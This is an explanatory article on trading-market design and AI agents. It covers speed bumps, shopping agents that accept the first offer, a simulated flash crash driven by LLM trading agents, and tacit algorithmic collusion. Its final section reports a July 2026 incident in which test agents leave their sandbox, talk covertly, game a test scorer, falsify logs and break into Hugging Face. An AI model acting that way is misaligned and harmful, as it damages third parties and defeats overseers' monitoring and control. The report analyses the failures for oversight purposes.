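Exchanges do copy one another. The New York Stock Exchange had opposed IEX's speed bump, but less than a year after the SEC approved it, NYSE proposed an identical delay for one of its smaller exchanges, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American*.

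Budish, Lee and Shim conclude that regulators wouldn't have to force every exchange to change. Regulators could temporarily bar rivals from copying the first exchange that does, or reduce the cost of setting up a new exchange. The economists' rough calculations suggest that a fairly small push would be enough. The theory fits the fact that large exchanges have kept continuous trading, but the exchanges might also have kept it because their customers prefer it. The model also assumes that traders can switch between exchanges at no cost.

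### Taiwan switches back

Taiwan provides the best real test of whether customers are right to prefer continuous trading. The Taiwan Stock Exchange used to trade shares in repeated auctions. Between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, and in 2020 it switched to continuous trading.

According to Aldridge, a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues found that the switch made small and medium-sized companies' shares easier to trade and their prices more efficient, meaning they reflected information better. Those shares also rose in value. Large companies' prices became only marginally more efficient. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more money than before.

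This is fairly strong evidence against making people wait several seconds, especially in shares that trade rarely. It is much weaker evidence about the proposal for American shares, because five seconds is fifty times as long as 100 milliseconds. The improvement was also weakest in large companies' shares, which most resemble those that American firms race to trade. Supporters of batch auctions would also have predicted the losses among individual investors.

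As of late 2026, speed bumps and batch auctions are both used mainly at the edges of the market. IEX still uses its 350-microsecond delay. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that no major exchange has replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. In Europe, exchanges such as Cboe's and the London Stock Exchange Group's Turquoise offer them as an extra service, according to *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025). Use of that service is growing. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* reports that in April 2026 ESMA asked for evidence on a shift between 2022 and 2025 from continuous public trading to frequent batch auctions, closing auctions and firms that trade directly with their own customers.

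### Shopping agents that take the first offer

In share trading, the exchange's rules reward whoever arrives first, and the way AI shopping agents choose between sellers can create a similar reward. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay.

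The customers wanted Mexican food or a building contractor. Each asked for one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase succeeded only if it met every requirement, and the customer's benefit was then the value of the order minus its price. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The agents ran on commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and on smaller open models.

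Agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage for answering first, though it was only about 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%) when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. They warn that businesses would gain more from replying faster than from making better offers, which could start an arms race over response time.

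The acceptance rates alone don't show how much customers lost, because the first offer may also be a good one. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses at the start, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the best possible result for customers. Accepting the first offer seems to do more harm when bad offers can arrive early. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may wait longer before accepting.

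In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect speed to matter in bargaining too. They imagine personal AI assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. The assistants bid, give way on some preferences, and compensate each other for doing so. Because users want the best deal, they may come to prefer assistants that negotiate faster and faster. The researchers call this "high-frequency negotiation" and suggest it could become as important to society as high-frequency trading is now.

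No market data supports this prediction yet. It describes a more useful kind of speed than racing to trade at an outdated price, because an assistant that can go through a thousand proposals in a second may find a compromise that two people would have been too tired to look for. But Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better deals for their users, so people who can afford the best ones may keep getting better deals than everyone else. If the hotel accepts the first reasonable bid, those people will also get the room before anyone else has replied.

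### Collecting offers before comparing them

A marketplace could borrow the batch auction's main idea by holding all offers until a deadline. Suppose a customer values a meal at $22. One restaurant offers it for $12 after one second, and another offers the same meal for $10 after three. An agent that takes the first offer leaves its customer $10 better off. If the marketplace waits ten seconds and delivers both offers together, the agent can choose the cheaper one and leave the customer $12 better off. The slower restaurant then has no reason to spend money on answering two seconds sooner, and few customers would mind the ten-second wait.

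Bansal and colleagues didn't test this remedy, but another of their experiments suggests it could work. They gave agents a list of three identical businesses in different orders. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini chose each position about equally often, so these models seem to treat a list more evenly than a series of offers. One small open model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. Shuffling the list for each customer would at least keep that bias from favoring any one business.

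Collecting offers until a deadline would work less well here than it does for shares. One share of SPY is the same as any other, so an auction only has to compare prices. Restaurants and contractors differ in quality and in what they include, so the agent still has to judge which offer suits its customer, and a long list might confuse it. A deadline also wouldn't remove false claims, and some of the models tested were misled by invented awards and reviews.

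A marketplace that earns money by selling businesses faster access to customers might resist the change for the same reason that exchanges do. But customers can tell their shopping agents to collect three offers before buying, whereas investors can't make an exchange wait for more bids.

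## Language-model agents that trade

Trading agents built on large language models are extremely slow by the standards of high-frequency trading. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, timed the most widely used academic design, TradingAgents, and found that even its fastest configuration took more than four minutes to reach a decision. At Eurex, the fastest firms' machines have less than 43 nanoseconds to do so. In TradingAgents, language models in the roles of analysts, researchers, traders and risk managers go through prices, company accounts and news, debate their findings, and settle on an order.

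A language model can respond to a sentence nobody anticipated and drop its earlier plan because of it, unlike a program with stored triggers. A person could keep up with one such agent fairly easily. But thousands of agents may run on the same model and read the same news, so they may all reach the same decision within a few minutes of each other.

### Who lets them trade

The clearest sign of wide use comes from small investors. Robinhood, an American broker that serves them, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. That count doesn't measure how much money the accounts hold or how often their agents trade without asking the owner.

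Professional firms seem more cautious. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) described a similar practice, in which firms used deep learning to look for new trading signals, then put those signals into simpler programs whose behaviour they could predict. Hall is an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the whole financial system. He also cited a Dutch survey in which firms that trade their own money mostly used linear and logistic regression, which are close to the weighted sums that MacKenzie's interviewees described.

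A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026 covers AI agents at financial firms generally. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The figures don't show how many of these agents can place orders in a market.

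### Fifteen designs and seven programs

Wang and Saxena, computer scientists at Texas A&M University, started with 127 papers published since 2023 and kept the 15 that gave enough detail to assess an agent that makes its own trading decisions. Seven of the 15 designs had released code.

Wang and Saxena looked for controls much like those that brokers and exchanges use. No paper described a way to halt trading without first waiting for the language model to answer. None described a system that both recorded the source of a news item and required a second source before the agent acted on it. A paper may leave out a control that the program has, so they also examined the code. None of the seven programs enforced a limit on losses or holdings outside the language model. TradingAgents had a field for a stop-loss price, but the model simply filled it in as part of its report. QuantAgent's paper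 described a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the released program had neither.

Two of the programs also ran code that the model wrote directly on the user's computer, without isolating it. An attacker who planted instructions in a news story could therefore run commands on that computer.

None of the seven can send an order to a market by itself. To trade with one, a user must connect it to a broker, and American brokers must apply the Market Access Rule's checks. But those checks are suited to catching a mistake by one participant, like Knight's or Citigroup's. An order for 300 shares passes easily, and a check on one customer's order can't show that hundreds of other customers' agents are sending the same one.

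### One headline, three models

Wang and Saxena tested how language models trade under stress by giving the same task to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon and had to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. The researchers varied the price change over the last five minutes from −6% to +6%, whether the holding was new or already down 3%, and whether the model saw an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounts. Each model responded three times to each of the 108 combinations.

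DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares.

Without a headline, the models differed much more. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its holding was new, but sometimes sold if the holding was losing money. A bad headline would therefore make agents running on any of the three models sell together, but a fall in price alone would not.

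Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000 a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cost its shareholders $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, and all three models sold everything when shown a version of it. When shown the false Associated Press tweet of 2013, DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions and Gemini in 96%. Luna almost always held its shares after that tweet and after a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and nearly all its answers said the news needed confirmation.

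The researchers had changed one detail of the tweet, replacing "Barack Obama" with "the President". When they put the name back, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Gemini seems to have recalled the event rather than assessed the claim, and such recall would not help it with a new hoax.

Luna's answer is more useful because it would apply to a story Luna had never seen. Waiting for confirmation has a cost, as in Dugast and Foucault's model, but that cost should matter less for someone's retirement savings than for a firm competing over microseconds. Luna still sold in response to the invented SEC investigation about three times in four, so its caution depended on the story.

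### Four hundred agents in one market

Wang and Saxena put these measured responses into a simulated market for one share worth $100. Each second, the price moves according to

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where λ is the effect of a single share on the price. It starts at 0.04 cents and can rise to five times that when prices have been volatile, because real buyers thin out in a volatile market. Value traders, who know that the share is worth $100, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price falls below that. Each AI agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, the time TradingAgents needed, with the agents' turns spread across that interval.

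A short calculation shows how much selling this market can take. The price keeps falling until the value traders buy as many shares a second as everyone else sells, so

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

An ordinary large sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes is 200 shares a second, which gives a fall of $2.50. The simulation gave 2.6%. In a market with 400 agents, the false headline reaches 14 in 15 of them, because 14 of the 15 designs take in news. These agents have slightly fewer shares to sell, 112,000, but they sell them within about four minutes. That is 467 shares a second, which gives a fall of $5.80. The simulated fall was larger, at 9.6%, probably because the sales arrive in lumps of 300 shares and each has more effect once the price is volatile.

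| Average deepest fall, 400 agents | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini | Any model, with halts and loss limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Large sale | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Crash that starts elsewhere | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |

Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, in 92% with 200, and in every run with 300 or more. The price recovered within minutes as value traders bought, but the agents had already sold most of their owners' shares at least 5% below their value. An attacker who had bet against the share before posting the headline would have profited without hacking any agents.

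The other two rows involve no attacker. In the third, someone else sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, which by itself lowers the price 9.2%, about as far as the Dow fell in May 2010. DeepSeek's agents respond to the falling price and their own losses by selling too. Because the first seller is still selling, the fall reaches 17.3% with 400 agents and 23.7% with 800. Luna's agents ignore price changes, so they don't deepen the fall. The 17.3% figure depends on only nine DeepSeek answers in each situation, but it mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% when the researchers redrew those answers at random.

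Faster agents made this crash worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall grew from 17.3% to 35.9%. These agents push the price further in the direction it is already moving, so extra speed lets them move it more before the value traders can respond. In Sandberg's examples, by contrast, a quicker controller steadies the system.

### Why the exchange's pause didn't start

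The simulated market could also use a version of limit up-limit down, which pauses trading if a price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a 5% band around its recent average. The false headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs, which covered all three models with 200 and 400 agents.

This is because the agents are slow. Their orders arrive over about four minutes, so the band has time to follow the five-minute average down. With 400 DeepSeek agents and the band in force, the price fell 8.2%. If it falls steadily from $100 to $91.80 over four minutes, by the end the five-minute average is about $96.70 and the lower limit is about $91.90. The price reaches the limit just as the selling finishes, so it doesn't stay there for 15 seconds.

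In the crash that started elsewhere, the exchange did pause trading about twice in each run, but the fall still reached 12.9%. The agents' orders queued during each pause and went ahead afterwards.

The controls that worked best sat between the model and the broker. One, which Wang and Saxena call the fast path, freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes, without calling the language model, if the price drops unusually far within a minute. The trigger is three times the normal one-minute variation, which in this market is a fall of at most about 0.25%. The exchange's price band is at least twenty times as wide. Two agents selling at almost the same moment can be enough to start a freeze, which then keeps hundreds of other orders from reaching the market.

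An exchange couldn't apply such a sensitive trigger to all traders. Even in calm hours, the fast path stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times an hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A false alarm does little harm when it stops only the agents, since their owners rarely need to trade in the next ten minutes and other people can keep trading.

The second control caps each agent's holding at 300 shares and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3%, leaving it with the shares it holds. The control uses the broker's prices, so a false story can't affect it. When Wang and Saxena replaced this halt with an ordinary stop-loss, which sells the shares at the same 3% loss, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half. One agent's forced sale pushed the next past its own limit, as can happen with chains of stop orders in real markets.

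Wang and Saxena tested whether a halt would trap investors in a share that had really lost value, using true news that cut the share's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents drove the price roughly another 10% below its new value, and their owners did 4 to 6 percentage points worse than if they had held on. With the fast path and loss limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. Investors still lost the 8%, which they could not have avoided by selling.

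### How far to trust the simulation

The value traders are the least realistic part of the simulation because they know what the share is worth and never stop buying. Real buyers may withdraw, as many did in May 2010, so a real crash could go deeper than the simulated one, and halting the agents might help less. Halting them could even do harm if they had become important buyers.

The agents are also more alike than real ones would be. They all hold the same share, and all can act on the headline within one four-minute cycle. When each agent instead took between one and ten minutes per decision, on its own schedule, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 did in 97%. When each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents no longer caused any crashes, but 400 still always did. Changes like these raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash but don't remove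 the danger.

That number also grows with the size of the market. The simulated share is thinly traded, since selling $12 million of it moves the price by 2.6%. In a market five times deeper, a crash took about 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, though those agents would all have to trade the same share on one model's decisions. Agents that pick different shares for different owners would fall far short of that number in any one share on most days, but they might reach it in a share that is popular with small investors.

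The test also gave the models no way to look anything up. An agent with web access could have searched for a second report of the SEC investigation before selling. Wang and Saxena tried a simple form of this by letting agents act on a headline only if another source confirmed it. This check completely prevented the headline crash but had no effect on the two crashes that began with falling prices. It also fails if the second source has copied the first. When the check did not cover a random half of 400 agents, the market crashed in at least 88% of runs.

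The simulated exchange pause is also simpler than the real one. The real price band moves only in steps of at least 1%, so it would follow a falling price less closely and might have triggered some pauses. Unlike the simulated pause, a real one ends in an auction.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how likely such a crash is. It's much better evidence that a price band designed for sudden moves can fail to trigger when hundreds of slow agents sell together, and that a prompt asking a model to manage risk is no substitute for a limit it can't override. The researchers did check one important shortcut, the use of stored answers. In 15 runs, Luna itself made the agents' decisions during the ten minutes after the headline, at the prices its own sales had produced. The market crashed as often as it had with the stored answers.

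### Profits without an agreement

Agents can also harm a market by trading too little. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024), using simulated traders that learn from experience which strategies make money. Their main result, according to Hall, is that in some conditions the traders made almost as much money as a cartel would, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

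An invented example shows how this can happen. Two programs learn that a share is worth $1 more than its price. Every share they buy raises the price by a third of a cent, and both programs pay the final price for all their shares. If they compete, each does best by buying 100 shares. Together they raise the price by 67 cents, and each earns $33.33. If each buys only 75, the price rises by 50 cents and each earns $37.50.

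Either program could cheat by buying about 112 shares while the other buys 75. It would earn $42.19 in that round, $4.69 more than by not cheating. But the price would rise more than its rival expected, and the rival could respond by buying 100 shares in each of the next two rounds. The program that cheated would then earn $4.17 less in each of those rounds, losing more in total than it gained. Programs that trade against each other often enough can learn this by trial and error, even if they interact only through the price.

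Such punishment works only if a program can detect from the price that its rival has cheated. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found these price-triggered strategies in markets with little noise. In noisy markets, the programs reached high profits by trading too cautiously. A plausible reason is that a program that buys heavily and happens to lose money may stop buying heavily, so it never gets the later results that would show the loss was bad luck.

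This hurts other investors. In the example, the price reflects half of the good news when the programs hold back and two-thirds when they compete. Hall reports that prices in the study also contained less information and that the market became less liquid.

There are good reasons to doubt that real markets would look like this. A third trader with the same information could buy 75 shares, which would halve the first two programs' profits to $18.75 each, so the arrangement needs a small group that outsiders can't easily join. A firm whose program had become too cautious would also gain by training it better. And the programs in the study learned by trading repeatedly against one another, whereas a language model is already trained before it starts trading. The result matters most for specialised markets where a handful of firms compete every day, as in London's latency-arbitrage races.

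Regulators would struggle to prove wrongdoing if each program had merely learned what was most profitable. Hall notes that Britain already holds trading managers responsible for what their programs do. He suggests training the programs to follow exchanges' and regulators' rule books, then testing whether they value compliance or have only learned not to get caught.

### The Bank of England's changing view

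In his 2024 speech, Hall imagined two trading programs. The first, "Val", estimates what a share is really worth and trades better than people do, so investors move their money to it and to programs like it. Prices become more accurate in ordinary times, but most of the market then depends on similar reasoning, and an event outside the programs' experience can make them all wrong at once. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders, which nearly collapsed in 1998. The second program, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. If Flo earns most in panics, it might learn to make them worse.

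Hall recommended long testing against other programs, limits that stop a program after losses, and a kill switch. Wang and Saxena's result suggests that the loss limits should halt a program rather than sell its holdings. Hall had already warned that similar stop-loss rules at many firms can produce a wave of selling.

The Bank has become more worried since then. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no threat to the whole system from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank was simulating how agents might trade, with a focus on herding, and rejected the committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June, Breeden signalled for the first time that increasingly capable agents might need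 their own rules (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026).

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in his talk "Principals and Agents", listed among the Bank of England's *Speeches*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) summarises Hall's concerns as collusion, greater volatility and a threat to the supply of standing offers to buy and sell.

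Two weeks later, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It also saw growing connections between financial firms that depend on the same technology and suppliers. Business Quarter reports that the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. But it warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended.

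### A person for every order

In her June speech, Breeden said that regulators had not written their rules with autonomous agents in mind, and that having a person check everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". If 150,000 agents each made a decision every four minutes, they would make 37,500 decisions a minute, and checking each one for 30 seconds would take 18,750 people working without a break. Most of those decisions would ordinarily be to do nothing, but after a frightening headline most could be orders to sell.

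Each owner could instead approve their own agent's orders. That would spread out the work, but many owners would be busy or asleep, and those who did respond would have to judge the same false headline in a few minutes. People who see warnings all the time can end up clicking through them, as the Citigroup trader did with 711 messages. Approval still makes sense for rare and large decisions, such as selling everything at once.

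Breeden's alternative is to monitor and contain the system as a whole. She raised the possibility of building public goals into agents' objectives, and of a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The simulated headline crash suggests that a switch triggered by large price moves could act too late. Stopping only the agents would do less damage to everyone else, but an exchange would first have to know which orders came from agents, and perhaps which model they used. It could use information that, according to Business Quarter, firms will need to establish: which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority.

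The Bank is studying such questions in Project Logos with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In the project, language-model agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market so that researchers can find out which features of the agents' design lead them to herd. Breeden described the project's purpose in June but gave no results.

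### Could varied agents steady the market?

Hall thought it quite possible that AI models would at first make markets more diverse and resilient. Models trained on different data and built to profit over different periods might trade as differently as people do, and some would then buy what others were selling.

Wang and Saxena's simulation offers some support. In the crash that started elsewhere, the fall was 12.8% with a mixture of the three models, compared with 17.3% with DeepSeek alone. Doubling the number of value traders helped even more. The fall was then 8.6% despite 400 DeepSeek agents, slightly less than the original 9.2% with no agents. An AI agent that could estimate a share's value and kept buying when the price was below it would have the same effect.

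But mixing the three models did little to prevent a crash after the headline, because they all interpreted it the same way. The mixed group caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents, the same rate as DeepSeek alone. Giving agents different instructions, such as to save for the long term or to follow trends, cut the rate to 4% with 200 agents, though 400 agents still caused a crash in every run. One drawback was that Luna's trend-following agents sold when prices fell, which Luna's agents had never done under the original instructions.

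Different models may be less independent than they seem. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. The average correlation between the forecasters' errors was about 0.7 if the study used the standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of forecasters and *r* is that correlation. Wang and Saxena also cite Ross and colleagues, who found that more capable models behaved more alike when they read the same misleading commentary.

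Hall guessed that markets would become less diverse over the medium term. Once firms agree on the best way to build a trading model, investors have little reason to pay for a different model that usually earns less, even if it would be the only one buying in a crash.

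## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI hadn't intended this, and didn't realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The agents could write and run their own programs, whereas a trading agent can only buy, sell or hold. A trading agent's orders also pass through a broker and an exchange, and the exchange can pause trading. Once OpenAI's agents had reached the internet, there was no equivalent of an exchange to pause them.

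The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept the agents off the internet. It also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), an Associated Press report, names two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable one still in internal testing. The unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, drove most of the attack.

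Most of the public evidence comes from two documents published on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives a timeline, mostly to the minute. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did and why. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

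### Eight days to the first alert

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents begin leaving messages for one another |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on Hugging Face's computers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
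| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the unreleased model |

OpenAI's alert came 7 days and 20 hours after the agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's computers. Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert. This delay was more than seven times as long as Knight Capital took to stop its faulty program. OpenAI connected the two incidents four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and stopped training the model five days after that.

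Hugging Face's staff were much quicker. The agents got in on a Saturday, and according to Dubach's summary of the company's technical report, Hugging Face cut them off on the Monday. A language model that sorts security alerts helped flag the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

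The attack was slow compared with high-frequency trading. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 for the busiest day, 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds. Knight's program made almost 1,500 trades a second. The count covers only the actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct, so the true pace was probably somewhat higher.

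Even so, the agents had far more time than they needed. At the pace of 11 July, they could have taken about 60,000 actions before OpenAI's first alert. Less than 13 hours after running their first command, they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers. They then copied private data and downloaded four private collections of the company's code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that users download.

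### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test and meant each to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave one another messages through an internal service they all used. By the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The trouble began with unsolvable tasks in ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program. Some of the weaknesses can't be exploited, which the test's developers hadn't intended. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

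According to METR, agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to trick the program that scored the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer and reject any they hadn't earned. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for a way around this check, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

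As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had and passed.

OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions online. METR's explanation seems better because it accounts for why agents kept going when they could already produce the answers. However, it is based on the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, all supplied by OpenAI. METR's team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The 700 agents also may not all have had the same aim.

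No published account suggests that the agents set out to do harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but that did not make the attack easier to stop.

### Would slower agents have been caught?

At a tenth of their actual speed, the agents would have needed about 130 hours, or five and a half days, to gain the same access to Hugging Face's computers. They would still have finished more than two days before OpenAI's first alert. But Hugging Face cut the agents off after about two days, so slower agents would probably have got much less from the company. Speed therefore helps to explain how much Hugging Face lost, but it explains very little of OpenAI's delay.

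The number of agents mattered more to the attack than the speed of any one of them. If 700 agents shared the 7,677 actions of 11 July equally, each took about 11 that day. Having many agents helped because one agent's discovery was soon available to all the others. METR found that the agents together reached goals none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks.

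The claim that there were too many agents to watch is harder to defend. The message board received about nine messages and files a minute, roughly a quarter of the message traffic in an average large New York Stock Exchange share in early 2001. One person couldn't have read them all for five days, but a small team or a monitoring program could have. Somebody needed to read only one message to learn that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. The number of agents had also made them easier to notice. On 4 July, agents in an earlier round of the test used the shared service so heavily that it stopped working, and staff investigating the failure found that agents had taken control of it.

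### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI already had programs that read its models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. But it used them mainly to monitor its own staff's use of coding agents, and they didn't cover the test. OpenAI says the system it has now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this judgement after the event, when it knew what to look for.

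A monitor also needs a record that the agents can't change. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read.

A lack of monitoring can't explain the whole delay, because people at OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour well before July. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team saw agents reach the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June an automatic alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

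After the failure on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

OpenAI doesn't explain in its report why the staff let the June run continue. One likely reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so an alert about hacking may have looked like the test working normally. Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. OpenAI says that in early July they didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had identified it a week earlier. This fits Sandberg's warning about control lapsing when one layer loses touch with the next.

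The warnings are the strongest evidence about what went wrong. Staff had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in, which was ample time for people to stop a test. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, goes further and calls the episode a colossal failure of supervision and procedure, on top of the failures of the models and the sandbox.

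Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to describing the agents as acting on their own. In the report WTOP News carried, he says that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system followed its instructions. He is right about the safeguards, but his claim about instructions doesn't fit METR's finding that agents joined the attack while recognising in their reasoning that it fell outside their tasks.

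### Two companies, one attack

On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not which model the system used or who was running it. It suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely available model without safeguards. It reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

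The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and at first had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, and that OpenAI's systems had appeared in its own investigation. The two companies then realized that they were probably investigating the same incident.

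This delay did no further harm to Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out, but it did harm OpenAI because the tests kept running. On 19 July, agents using another unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's shared service. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. One agent also solved its assigned task three minutes before staff began shutting the test down.

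If OpenAI had recognised its own agents in Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, it could have prevented what followed, but not the break-in itself.

### Thirty minutes to decide

In June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but OpenAI now expects staff to justify continuing after an alert. The monitoring system should notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

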